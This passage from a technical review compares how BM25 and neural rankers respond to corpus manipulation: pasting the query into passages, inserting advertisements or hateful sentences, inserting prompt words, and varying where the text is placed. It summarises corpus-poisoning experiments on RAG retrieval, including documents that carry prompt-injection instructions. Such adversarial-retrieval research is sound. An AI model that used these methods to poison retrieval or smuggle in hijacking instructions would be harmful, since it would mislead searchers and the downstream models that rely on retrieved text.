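- A single 20-word claim gives 0.33, about as much as three copies of the 7-word question.
- If the vectors of scrambled words partly cancel, u is shorter. At half the length, one 7-word copy gives 0.23.
- A passage that already has a similarity of 0.80 rises to only 0.84 with one copy. That small gain is enough for first place if the four passages above it lie between those values.

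Cross-encoders don't form a separate document vector, so the toy example doesn't apply to them. They probably respond to copied text because of their training. Relevant passages tend to share words with the query, so a network trained on them probably learns to treat matching words as evidence of relevance. Ordinary training data doesn't teach it that someone might have added those words on purpose.

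### Short statements and newer encoders

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) measured the kind of similarities assumed in the toy example. Their main subject is an attack that uses a dual encoder's weights to compose nonsense text with a high score. As a simple baseline, they tried query stuffing, appending one copy of an MS MARCO query to a short, unrelated toxic statement. They tested 50 queries on each of nine encoders, and later on three newer ones. Without the query, no statement reached the first ten results. The table covers the eight encoders that use cosine similarity.

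| Dual encoder | Similarity, statement alone | Similarity with the query | Ranked first | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 27% | 59% |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 10% | 33% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 29% | 57% |
| MPNet | 0.00 | 0.60 | 6% | 33% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 0.64 | 84% | 90% |
| Stella | 0.20 | 0.79 | 38% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.13 | 0.91 | 98% | 100% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 0.74 | 16% | 47% |

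MiniLM-L6 is a dual encoder and a different model from the cross-encoder MiniLM. First-place rates ranged from 6% for ANCE to 59% for Contriever among the four encoders that use an unscaled dot product.

These rates are far above the 0.0% to 6.8% that Tamber and Lin found for one copy in a random passage, even though Ben-Tov and Sharif put the query at the end, where it generally helps less. The main reason is probably that Ben-Tov and Sharif use shorter texts. One of their statements has 12 words, and in the toy example a 6-word query gives a similarity of 0.45 when added to 12 unrelated words but only 0.10 when added to 58. Copying the query therefore works much better for spreading a short slogan than for promoting a whole paragraph.

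The toy example assumes that unrelated texts have vectors at right angles, which is realistic for MPNet and MiniLM-L6. Both gave unrelated statements a similarity of almost exactly zero. But they gave the combined text about 0.6, more than the toy example predicts, so the query counted for more than its share of the words. The assumption fails for E5, which gave an unrelated statement 0.69. E5's vectors lie in a narrow range of directions, and small differences decide the ranking. For one query that Ben-Tov and Sharif print, the best genuine passages scored 0.859 and 0.854, and the average stuffed statement, at 0.881, would have outranked both. Arctic's stuffed statements scored only 0.64 on average but usually came first, so raw similarities can't be compared between models.

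Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model built on a large language model, was the most easily fooled of all twelve. Copying the query moved the statement to first place for 98% of queries, compared with 96% for the optimised attack, which needs the model's weights. Copying the query worked far less often on GTE-ModernBERT, at 16%, so a model's age alone doesn't explain how easily it is fooled. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that encoders built on large language models resist optimised attack text better than older ones do. Their attack tests did not cover plain copied queries, and the Qwen3-Embedding result is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of robustness go together. The evidence for rerankers is older, since all four of Tamber and Lin's cross-encoders are built on language models from 2019 and 2020.

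Copying also depends on knowing the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif stuffed passages with half of the MS MARCO queries on a subject such as Harry Potter and tested them on the other half. Stuffing failed on all of the nine encoders except Contriever. With 100 passages aimed at MS MARCO queries in general, seven of the nine encoders never ranked a stuffed passage in the top ten. Arctic ranked one there for 8.0% of queries.

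### How neural rankers count repeated words

Some neural rankers have learned something like BM25's diminishing credit for repeated words. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) looked for this behaviour inside TAS-B, a six-layer dual encoder.

The study used activation patching. It ran the encoder on a passage with the filler word "a" at the end, then on the same passage with a query word in place of "a". It then repeated the first run but replaced one component's output with that component's output from the second run. If the relevance score moved towards the second run's score, the component must carry information about the added word.

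For passages that already ranked well, three of the encoder's 72 attention heads, components that let the representation of one word draw on others, carried most of the effect. Two of them linked the added word to its earlier occurrences. By the last two layers, the information had collected in the opening marker, whose representation serves as the document's vector. Training thus gave TAS-B a mechanism that works somewhat like a word counter.

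Van Marken and Petcu then added up to about ten copies of the word. When another copy raised the score, the influence of the relevant heads grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Beyond about five copies, the components tied to the repeated word stopped helping, and only the other query words in the passage still helped. Fang and colleagues wanted a ranking formula to have a similar preference for distinct query words.

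But adding another copy often lowered the score. It did so for about 8% of passages that already had one inserted copy, and for about 39% of those that had ten. The toy model cannot reproduce this, because each copy of q moves the document's vector closer to the query. BM25 cannot either, if the word has a positive weight. The passages in this experiment end in strings such as "fleas fleas fleas fleas", unlike anything the encoder saw in training, which may be why its behaviour becomes erratic.

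Ben-Tov and Sharif noticed a related limit when repeating whole queries. Filling about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with copies of one query worked less well than using a single copy. In Tamber and Lin's experiments, each additional copy helped, but they tested at most three, diluted in much longer passages. The best number of copies probably depends on the encoder and the length of the passage, and these experiments don't establish what it is.

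In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to break down an encoder's representation of each token into a few active features out of 32,768. They then ranked documents by applying BM25, a formula based on word counts, to those features instead of words. For both single-vector encoders they tested, this method ranked documents better than the encoder's own similarity score. Adding up a feature's activations across the document worked slightly better than keeping only the strongest one, so repetition inside these models carries useful information. That doesn't prove that the encoders' normal scores use this information, and the researchers did not test manipulated text.

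### BM25 under the same manipulation

Tamber and Lin didn't test BM25, so their results don't show that copied queries affect neural rankers more than BM25. In the first version of their paper, they call raising passages this way in word-matching systems "likely a trivial task". The BM25 formula also suggests that it is easy. One pasted question was enough to lift the motorcycle passage above some genuine ones, whereas one copy almost never got a random passage into first place on most of the dual encoders.

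In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with BGE-small, a dual encoder with 33 million parameters. For each query, they added five documents to the collection, containing either the query alone or the query followed by unrelated instructions from a test set of prompt-injection attacks. The table shows the effect on nDCG@10.

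| Collection and ranker | Unaltered | Query alone | Query plus other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| SciFact, BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.181 |
| NFCorpus, BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.205 |

With the extra text, both rankers lost about 62% of their score on SciFact and about 41% on NFCorpus. The SciFact result is poor evidence of which ranker would better resist a weaker manipulation. If a query has one relevant document and five planted ones push it from first place to sixth, nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.36, a loss of 64%. Both rankers lost nearly that much, so the planted documents had probably taken the top five places for nearly every query, and the test could not show a difference between the rankers.

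On NFCorpus, when the planted documents contained only the query, BGE-small lost 60% of its score and BM25 lost 43%. At least one planted document with the extra text reached the top ten for 98.8% of queries under BGE-small and 87.6% under BM25. NFCorpus queries average only about two and a half content words, which may help BM25. With the settings used earlier, a tiny document containing a query word once gets a multiplier of about 1.69, the same as an average-length document that uses the word four times. A medical abstract of average length that uses the word more than four times can therefore outscore a bare copy of a one-word query. BGE-small apparently scores the bare copy as a nearly perfect match.

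This is the best evidence here that a neural ranker can be more exposed to copied queries than BM25. But it comes from one small encoder and a collection of 3,633 documents, and the planted documents are much shorter than the random passages in Tamber and Lin's tests. The arithmetic suggests that BM25 is more exposed than the neural ranker when a passage of ordinary length contains a single copy of the query.

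Sung and colleagues also tested manipulators who know only part of the query. For 162 long SciFact claims, they put two randomly chosen content words from each claim, about a fifth of the total, into five planted documents along with the extra text. At least one planted document reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the claims, rising to 89.5% with four words. The ranker in this test combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning word counts into vectors, so the result doesn't show how a modern encoder would respond.

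*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compares BM25 with a dual encoder on a different manipulation, documents that carry instructions meant to hijack a language model. Most of the 14 combinations of attack and starting position, tested on 55 queries, showed no significant difference between the two rankers. Overall, the attacks tended to work better against the dual encoder, but nearly all of that difference came from one attack, whose documents ranked about 2.2 places higher under the dual encoder than under BM25.

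## How much off-topic text can a relevant document carry?

Off-topic injection works only if a passage that already ranks well doesn't fall too far once someone adds an advertisement or a slogan to it. BM25 will nearly always lower the passage somewhat because it corrects for length. Neural rankers have no such rule, and in an early test several of them tended to rank the padded version higher.

### The first sign that irrelevant text can help

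In *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022) gave rankers a query and two versions of a document and compared the scores. Each comparison counts as +1 if the altered version scores higher, −1 if the original does, and 0 if the scores are nearly equal. Scores are nearly equal if they differ by less than the median gap between neighbouring results in that ranker's top ten, since a smaller change would often leave the order unchanged. The average over all comparisons lies between −1 and +1.

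In one test, the researchers added a non-relevant sentence to each document. They used 9,260 query-document pairs from TREC 2019 and 6,346 from ANTIQUE, a collection with 200 test questions and graded answers.

| Ranker | Type | TREC 2019 | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word counting | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| BERT | Cross-encoder | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| MonoT5-large | Cross-encoder | +0.27 | +0.30 |
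| ANCE | Dual encoder | +0.39 | +0.41 |
| ColBERT | Dual encoder with a vector for each token | +0.33 | +0.34 |

An average of +0.33 could mean that a third of the documents scored higher and the rest hardly changed, or that 60% scored higher and 27% lower. The average also doesn't show how many places the documents moved in the ranking.

A general preference for long documents doesn't explain the TREC results. When MacAvaney and colleagues compared existing documents with the same relevance grade but different lengths, these five neural rankers averaged between −0.01 and +0.01. On ANTIQUE, several of them favoured longer documents, by as much as +0.23 for ANCE, so length may explain part of the effect there.

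The same rankers often gave lower scores after an addition that should have raised them. DocT5Query is a model that writes questions a document might answer, which search engines can add to the document to make it easier to find. Adding four such questions raised BM25's scores on TREC 2019 (+0.34) but lowered BERT's (−0.22) and MonoT5-base's (−0.54), so the two neural rankers do penalize some extra text.

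Most of the TREC documents in the test were not relevant to begin with. In the first version of *ABNIRML* (2020), whose overall figures differ somewhat from those in the later version, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues reported results for relevant and non-relevant documents separately. For the 2,501 pairs with a relevant document, the averages were −0.18 for BM25, +0.13 for BERT and +0.27 for MonoT5. For the other 6,759 pairs, they were +0.06, +0.29 and +0.51. The neural rankers favoured the padded version in both groups, but less so when the document was relevant, which is the case that matters most to a manipulator.

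BM25's results also show that some of the added text was still related to the query. BM25 can hardly raise a document's score unless the new text contains a query word, yet its average on ANTIQUE was +0.25, so at least a quarter of those documents must have gained noticeably. On TREC, the added sentence came from a passage that assessors had graded 0, according to the first version of MacAvaney and colleagues' paper. Assessors mostly grade passages that some search system retrieved for the query, so a passage graded 0 for the flea question may still be about fleas. Rewarding a second sentence about fleas is a smaller mistake than rewarding one about vodka.

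### Text from other queries' documents

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly avoided this problem by taking their off-topic text from documents that assessors had judged for other queries. They used the 43 queries of TREC 2019 and BM25's top 100 documents for each. They altered one document at a time, ranked it again among the 99 unaltered ones, and counted the places it moved. For comparison, they also inserted text from documents judged for the same query. With the text at the start of the document, the average rank shifts were:

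| Source of the added text | BM25 | Contriever | MonoT5 | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, grade 2 or 3 | gains 5.2 | gains 17.1 | gains 18.1 | gains 16.8 |
| Same query, grade 0 or 1 | gains 0.9 | gains 7.6 | gains 7.5 | gains 7.3 |
| Another query | loses 18.1 | loses 13.6 | loses 9.1 | loses 5.8 |

The middle row helps to explain the ABNIRML results. Adding text that is related to the query but doesn't answer it moved documents up by more than seven places under all three neural rankers and by less than one place under BM25. When the text came from another query, every ranker moved the documents down on average, but the neural rankers moved them down fewer places than BM25 did. Under the neural rankers, the documents dropped even less when the text was at the end.

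These losses are large for a list of 100. A document can lose from 0 to 99 places, depending on its starting rank, so the greatest possible average loss is 49.5 places. BM25's average loss is more than a third of that maximum, and ColBERT's is about an eighth.

ColBERT's scoring rule makes it hard for added text to do damage. Its score is

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of the query's i-th token and dⱼ that of the document's j-th token. Each query token contributes only its best match in the document. New tokens give it more candidates to choose from, so if the vectors of the original words stayed the same, an insertion could never lower the score. But the network computes each vector from the surrounding text, so an insertion changes the original vectors too, and ColBERT's loss probably comes from those changes. Contriever, by contrast, has to represent the original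 text and the addition in a single vector, and it had the largest loss of the three neural rankers.

BM25's larger loss may come partly from how the researchers chose the candidates. These 100 documents had the highest BM25 scores out of 8.8 million, so many of those scores are probably close together. Suppose they run evenly from 20 down to 15. Adding the 12-word vodka line lowers a typical score by about 5%, or 0.9 points in the middle of the list, which would move a document down about 17 places. A neural ranker may spread the same candidates over a wider range of scores, because they include both good and poor answers. The same drop in score would then move a document down fewer places.

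The direction of the change in score doesn't depend on that spacing, and it still differs between BM25 and the other rankers. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly used the ABNIRML measure with a threshold of zero, so any change counts. If exact ties were rare, their averages imply that off-topic text at the start lowered BM25's score for about 99% of the documents. It lowered the scores of Contriever and MonoT5 for about 83% and those of ColBERT for about 77%. The neural rankers therefore scored roughly a fifth of the documents higher with the off-topic text added.

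### Advertisements that fit the document

A real manipulator would probably insert something more useful than a passage about another topic. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly therefore tested promotional sentences for Finlandia vodka, Honda motorcycles, the MacBook, Russia and the Czech Republic. For one set, they took sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rejected and copied them unchanged into every document. For the other sets, they gave a language model the document and the item's name and asked for a promotional sentence that used the document's important keywords. The prompt didn't include the search query. It ended with the opening words of a compliant reply, because the models sometimes refused the task.

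Some of the results fit the passage well enough to be dangerous. For a passage on the symptoms of high blood pressure, the model generated text recommending the vodka as a way to unwind after a day spent "managing your high blood pressure". Other results were absurd, such as the claim that the vodka "helps you create the perfect plastic bag for your sous vide experience".

This table gives the average number of places lost with the sentence at the start.

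| Promotional sentence | BM25 | Contriever | MonoT5 | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from Wikipedia edits | 17.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 9.6 |
| Written by Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 12.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 9.5 |

Fitting the promotional sentence to the document reduced the drop in rank most under BM25 and made almost no difference under ColBERT. Documents fell less than two places further under BM25 than under any neural ranker when GPT-3.5 wrote the sentence, but four to seven places further when the sentence was copied. BM25's apparent resistance to promotional text therefore depends heavily on the text being a poor match for the document.

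The fitted sentences hurt a document less under BM25 because they repeat words from it. BM25 had ranked the document in its top 100 for the query, so some of those words are likely to be query words, and each extra mention of a query word raises the score. The blood-pressure sentence is 34 words long, almost three times the length of the vodka line, and contains "high", "blood" and "pressure" once each. In a 58-word passage, with the BM25 settings used earlier, the multiplier for each of those words changes as follows.

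| Mentions in the original passage | Original | With the copied vodka line | With the fitted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.54 |

If the searcher also typed "symptoms", which the sentence doesn't contain, the multiplier for a single mention of that word would fall from 1.00 to 0.81. The language model isn't given the query and repeats only some of its words, so the average document still drops in the ranking. Still, the averages imply that BM25 scores rose for about a fifth of the documents with GPT-3.5's sentences and fewer than 1% of those with copied sentences.

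No kind of promotional text improved a document's average rank, which Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly list as a limitation of the method. The manipulator loses some visibility but gets a message in front of the remaining readers. The averages cover all 100 candidates for each query, many of which don't answer it, so they don't show how much visibility a relevant passage would lose.

### Does the best passage stay near the top?

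For each query and ranker, Tamber and Lin took a top-ranked passage and inserted one or two random sentences at the start. They ranked the altered passage against the same competing passages as in their query tests. They also inserted single sentences into passages that GPT-4o had written to answer the query. Each cell gives the top-1 rate, then the top-5 rate, in percent.

| Ranker | Top passage, 1 sentence | Top passage, 2 sentences | GPT-4o passage of about 100 words, 1 sentence |
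|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5 / 34.2 | 0.8 / 16.1 | 24.1 / 55.7 |
| BGE-large | 8.7 / 56.3 | 3.5 / 34.6 | 35.7 / 70.1 |
| E5 | 9.9 / 66.4 | 3.1 / 39.2 | 38.8 / 72.6 |
| E5 (unsupervised) | 3.5 / 33.2 | 2.7 / 21.9 | 14.6 / 37.5 |
| Arctic | 8.9 / 56.1 | 2.5 / 32.2 | 36.1 / 68.9 |
| MiniLM | 0.4 / 62.5 | 0.2 / 42.9 | 41.0 / 76.7 |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4 / 57.3 | 0.4 / 34.8 | 35.5 / 74.4 |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0 / 42.1 | 0.0 / 29.1 | 25.2 / 64.9 |
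| RankT5-base | 7.2 / 74.4 | 3.1 / 55.9 | 54.2 / 84.1 |

The top-1 rate is a strict measure here because the collection still contains the original passage. The altered passage can rank first only if the random sentence raised its score. That happened for about one passage in ten with E5 but almost never with MiniLM or either version of MonoT5. BM25's rate would also be near zero, since a random sentence seldom contains a query word.

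MonoT5's rates here are lower than in the earlier experiments, where off-topic text raised its score for about one document in six. This is probably because those experiments covered 100 candidates of mixed quality, while Tamber and Lin selected passages that already had the ranker's highest scores. Almost any change to such a passage will lower its score. Unwarranted gains therefore seem to be more common among weak documents, as the first ABNIRML results also suggest.

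The original passage normally scores higher than its altered version, so when the altered version finishes in the top five, at most three other passages score higher. With one random sentence added, between 33% and 74% of the altered passages finished in the top five across the nine rankers. For most of these rankers, a manipulator who adds one random sentence to the best passage has a better than even chance of keeping it in the top five.

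More off-topic text lowers a passage's rank. A second off-topic sentence of average length raises the off-topic share of the passage from about a fifth to about a third. Adding it cut BGE-base's top-5 rate by more than half and the other rankers' rates by a quarter to two fifths.

### Passages written for the query

The rates are far higher for GPT-4o's passages, particularly the top-1 rates, which rose from 0.4% to 41.0% for MiniLM. Much of that increase occurs because the collection doesn't contain a clean copy of GPT-4o's passage, so the altered version only has to outrank the best real passage, not its own original.

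The top-5 rates are easier to compare, although the missing original still frees one place. When the GPT-4o passages were about 50 words long, close to the average length in MS MARCO, they had an advantage with only some rankers. The rate rose from 42.1% to 60.2% for MonoT5-large and from 34.2% to 49.3% for BGE-base, but it barely changed for E5 and Arctic and fell from 33.2% to 26.0% for the unsupervised E5.

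Tamber and Lin suggest that generated passages do well because they are coherent and complete, while MS MARCO passages are often fragments of web pages. Longer generated passages also dilute the inserted sentence, which makes up about a twelfth of a 200-word passage. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because although Arctic's top-1 rate rose steadily from 27.2% at 50 words to 40.6% at 200, E5's was highest at 100 words and fell to 27.6% at 200.

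A manipulator who adds an off-topic sentence to a fluent answer has to know what searchers want answered, as does one who pastes a query into a random passage. In the MS MARCO tests, a random passage with one copy of the query at the start ranked first at most 13% of the time. But a fluent answer with one off-topic sentence ranked first more often than that on nearly every ranker, and it also gives readers less reason to leave.

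### Hateful sentences

Tamber and Lin also tested whether the content of the inserted sentence matters. They took hateful statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text about social groups, and random MS MARCO sentences with the same distribution of lengths. They put one sentence at the start of each top-ranked passage.

The hateful versions reached the top five at least as often as the random ones on all nine rankers. The rates were 79.4% for hateful versions and 70.1% for random ones on BGE-large, 60.6% and 52.4% on MonoT5-large, and 90.3% and 81.0% on RankT5-base. MiniLM showed almost no difference, at 68.9% and 68.0%. The researchers matched the sentences for length, so length can't explain the gaps. One possible reason is that sentences from web pages often contain names and details that point to another topic, while general slurs contain fewer.

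Matching the lengths also raised BGE-large's top-5 rate with random sentences from 56.3% to 70.1%, presumably because ToxiGen's statements are shorter than ordinary web sentences and shorter insertions lower a passage's ranking less.

### Words from the ranker's own prompt

Adding words that come from no query can still raise a document's rank. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues inserted words from MonoT5's prompt into BM25's top 1,000 documents. Under MonoT5-base, five copies of "relevant:" at the start moved documents up by an average of 63.6 places for the 2019 queries and 51.2 for the 2020 queries. Under the three-billion-parameter version, even the most favourable arrangement of "relevant:" moved documents down 4.3 places in 2019 and up only 0.2 in 2020, but five copies of "important" moved them up 42.3 places in 2019. MonoT5-base doesn't seem to treat the insertion as a relevance judgment,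 since "relevant: false" worked better than "relevant: true". Even "information:", a comparison word that isn't in the prompt, moved documents up 111.7 places under the smallest version. None of these words raised documents under BM25, and "relevant:" lowered them by about 22 places. MonoT5's gains were generally smaller near the top of the list, so the method is less useful for passages that already rank well.

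### When is tolerance a fault?

A neural ranker can be right to lower a passage less than BM25 does when off-topic text is added. The flea passage with the vodka line still gives the lifespan of fleas, and if the passages below it don't, the searcher is better off when it stays where it is. BM25 lowers the passage without assessing the added sentence. It would lower the passage just as much for a useful sentence of the same length that contained no query words, such as "Adult insects can survive for several months."

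The difference between adding relevant and off-topic text is more informative than the loss alone. In the experiment by Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, a document with relevant text added at the start ranked 23 places higher under BM25 than one with off-topic text added there. The difference was also 23 places under ColBERT, 27 under MonoT5 and 31 under Contriever. By this measure, the neural rankers distinguished helpful additions from useless ones about as well as BM25 or better, though they ranked documents with either kind of addition more favorably than BM25 did.

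A ranker is clearly wrong to place the altered passage above its original, because the reader gets the same answer with more clutter. Adding one random sentence to the start of a top passage caused this error in 2.5% to 9.9% of cases on the dual encoders, 7.2% on RankT5-base, and fewer than 1% on the other three cross-encoders. BM25 largely lacks this weakness, but even on the neural rankers the error is much rarer than one might infer from the top-5 rates.

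Tamber and Lin also count a top-5 finish as a success for the manipulator. Whether that is fair depends on which passages the altered one outranks. If the vodka line lowers the flea passage's grade from 3 to 2, as the grading scale arguably implies, the passage should rank below every clean passage with a 3 but above those that don't answer the question. According to MacAvaney and colleagues, assessors gave the top grade to 7% of the roughly 215 passages they judged for each TREC 2019 query, or about 15, so for many queries a top-5 place would be too high for a passage graded 2. If an assessor would still give the altered passage a 3, the same place could be reasonable.

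A fair test would therefore start with passages that people graded after the alteration. It would check whether clean passages with equally good answers moved ahead of the altered one, and whether passages without an answer stayed behind it. Averaging rank shifts over 100 candidates can't show either, because it treats losing a place to a better answer the same as losing one to a useless document.

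Hateful or dangerous additions need a different standard because none of the four relevance grades covers harm. A passage that accurately lists the symptoms of high blood pressure and then recommends vodka may still be highly relevant to the query. A search company has good reason to remove that passage, but these results suggest that it can't rely on a relevance ranker to do so.

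## Does it matter where the text is inserted?

The position of inserted text makes no difference to BM25, but it affects most neural rankers. A copied query usually raises a document's rank most when inserted at the start, and off-topic text usually lowers it least when inserted at the end.

Tamber and Lin inserted one copy of the query into a random passage, and one random sentence into a top-ranked passage, at each of three positions. Their "middle" is a random gap between two words, so the inserted text may interrupt a sentence. Each cell gives the top-1 rate followed by the top-5 rate, in percent.

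| Ranker | Start, query | Start, off-topic | Middle, query | Middle, off-topic | End, query | End, off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 2.5 / 34.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 4.3 / 48.9 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 6.8 / 59.6 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 8.7 / 56.3 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 9.1 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| E5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 66.4 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 12.4 / 73.6 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 23.1 / 83.7 |
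| E5 (unsupervised) | 6.8 / 18.4 | 3.5 / 33.2 | 0.2 / 3.3 | 13.2 / 59.4 | 22.1 / 37.3 | 15.9 / 53.8 |
| Arctic | 0.6 / 4.3 | 8.9 / 56.1 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 12.2 / 77.7 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 14.0 / 83.9 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 0.4 / 62.5 | 5.6 / 21.2 | 4.9 / 84.1 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 0.4 / 57.3 | 3.7 / 15.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 0.2 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
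| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 7.2 / 74.4 | 4.5 / 17.9 | 4.9 / 85.4 | 2.5 / 12.6 | 14.2 / 97.3 |

MonoT5-base ranked 26.6% of random passages in the top five when the query was inserted at the start, but only 3.7% when it was inserted at the end. The pattern was reversed for an off-topic sentence, with 57.3% of the altered passages in the top five when the sentence came first and 96.9% when it came last. Like whole queries, keywords were more effective at the start of a random passage. Moving them to the end cut MiniLM's top-5 rate from 28.0% to 7.8%.

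Moving the off-topic sentence to the end also made most rankers more likely to score the altered passage above the original. MonoT5-base did so for 16.7% of passages, up from 0.4%, and E5 for 23.1%, up from 9.9%.

Two rankers don't follow the pattern for copied queries. The unsupervised E5 ranked 22.1% of random passages first with the query at the end and 6.8% with it at the start. In scrambled passages, the same model was fooled more often with the query at the start (20.4%) than at the end (2.5%), so it doesn't simply give more weight to endings. RankT5-base was easiest to fool with the query in the middle of a random passage. It shares a language model with MonoT5-base, so the difference between the two probably comes from how they were trained for ranking.

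Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly found the same general pattern over BM25's top 100 documents. Under Contriever, documents fell an average of 13.6 places when text from another query's documents was inserted at the start and 4.9 when it was inserted at the end. The average loss shrank from 9.1 places to 1.9 under MonoT5, and under ColBERT a loss of 5.8 places became a gain of 0.3. Under BM25, documents lost 18.1 places wherever the text was inserted.

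Fitting an advertisement to the document also helps most at the end. Under ColBERT, it made almost no difference at the start, but at the end a line copied from Wikipedia lowered the document by 3.2 places, while a sentence Llama 2 wrote to fit the document lowered it by 1.7. With GPT-3.5's sentences, the gap between BM25 and the neural rankers widened from less than two places at the start to between seven and nine at the end.

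### Genuine answers that come late

Several studies have moved genuine answers or recorded where they already appear, instead of inserting text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where in a passage the answer begins. One set of questions comes from SQuAD, whose passages average 117 words. A language model wrote the other set for educational web pages of 500 to 1,024 words. The table gives nDCG@10. The study ran some rankers on smaller samples, so comparisons within a row are safer than those between rows.

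| Ranker | SQuAD, answer in first 100 characters | SQuAD, answer after 500 characters | Web page, first third | Web page, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| BGE-M3, one vector | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.886 | 0.804 |
| BGE-M3, a vector for each token | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.921 | 0.867 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.643 |
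| BGE reranker v2-M3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

The dual encoders and ColBERTv2 were less reliable at finding answers late in a passage. The answer's position barely affected the three cross-encoders in the study, which seems to contradict the injection results for MonoT5 and MiniLM, but the two kinds of test measure different things. A cross-encoder could give a passage with a late answer a somewhat lower score and still rank it first if the other passages score much lower. An injected passage often competes with passages that have similar scores, including its own original version. The study's cross-encoders are also different models from MonoT5 and MiniLM, and the newer ones may have learned from more varied data. The study is therefore weak evidence that adding a reranker would make the position of injected text irrelevant.

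Position matters more in longer documents. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten embedding models on documents of up to 2,048 tokens in ten languages. They divided each document into 20 equal parts and calculated

position sensitivity = 1 − (score for the worst part / score for the best part)

so that 0 means the position of the answer makes no difference. The average was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for the longest group. In the longest group, nDCG@10 was thus typically about 41% lower for answers in the worst part than for answers in the best one. Most models did best with early answers, but NV-Embed-v2 did best with late ones. Someone who always pastes the query at the start would probably choose badly against that model.

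Position bias can also combine with other weaknesses. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) compared two documents for questions such as who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity. One document named the game twice and then gave a sentence about its reviews, without the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Six dual encoders scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of 250 pairs, and ColBERTv2 did so in 7.6%. The document without the answer was also shorter and more repetitive, so position explains only part of this result. In a separate test that changed only the answer's position, the six encoders still gave lower scores when the answer came later.

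### Does relevance spread to the text that follows?

Parry and co-authors suggest that a relevant sentence improves how a ranker treats the words after it. Through attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on the others, a sentence that matches the query could lend some of its apparent relevance to an advertisement that follows. They call this "attention bleed-through" and state the prediction as

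S(q, t₁ ⊕ t₀) > S(q, t₀ ⊕ t₁)

where S is the ranker's score, t₁ is the text more relevant to the query q, t₀ is the less relevant text and ⊕ joins them in order. The formula covers both halves of the general pattern. When someone pastes a query into a motorcycle passage, the query is t₁ and should go first. When someone adds vodka to a flea passage, the original passage is t₁ and the vodka should go last.

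A ranker that gave early words more weight would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, Parry and colleagues used a sentence encoder to find the sentence in each document that best matched the query, and inserted off-topic text directly before or after it. The table lists the average number of places documents lost for each insertion position, ordered by loss.

| Position of the off-topic text | Contriever | MonoT5 | ColBERT |
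|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the document | 13.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Just before the best-matching sentence | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Middle | 7.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Just after the best-matching sentence | 5.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| End of the document | 4.9 | 1.9 | gains 0.3 |

Text inserted after the best sentence lowers a document's rank less than text inserted before it, as bleed-through predicts. But it also comes later in the document, which alone would reduce the loss. If the best sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in a passage of three and a half sentences, the point just before it is on average 36% of the way through, and the point just after it 64%. By a rough estimate, using linear interpolation between the losses at the start, middle and end, position alone would then produce a difference of about 2.1 places for MonoT5, 2.5 for Contriever and 1.8 for ColBERT. The actual differences were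 3.8, 4.7 and 3.7, about twice as large.

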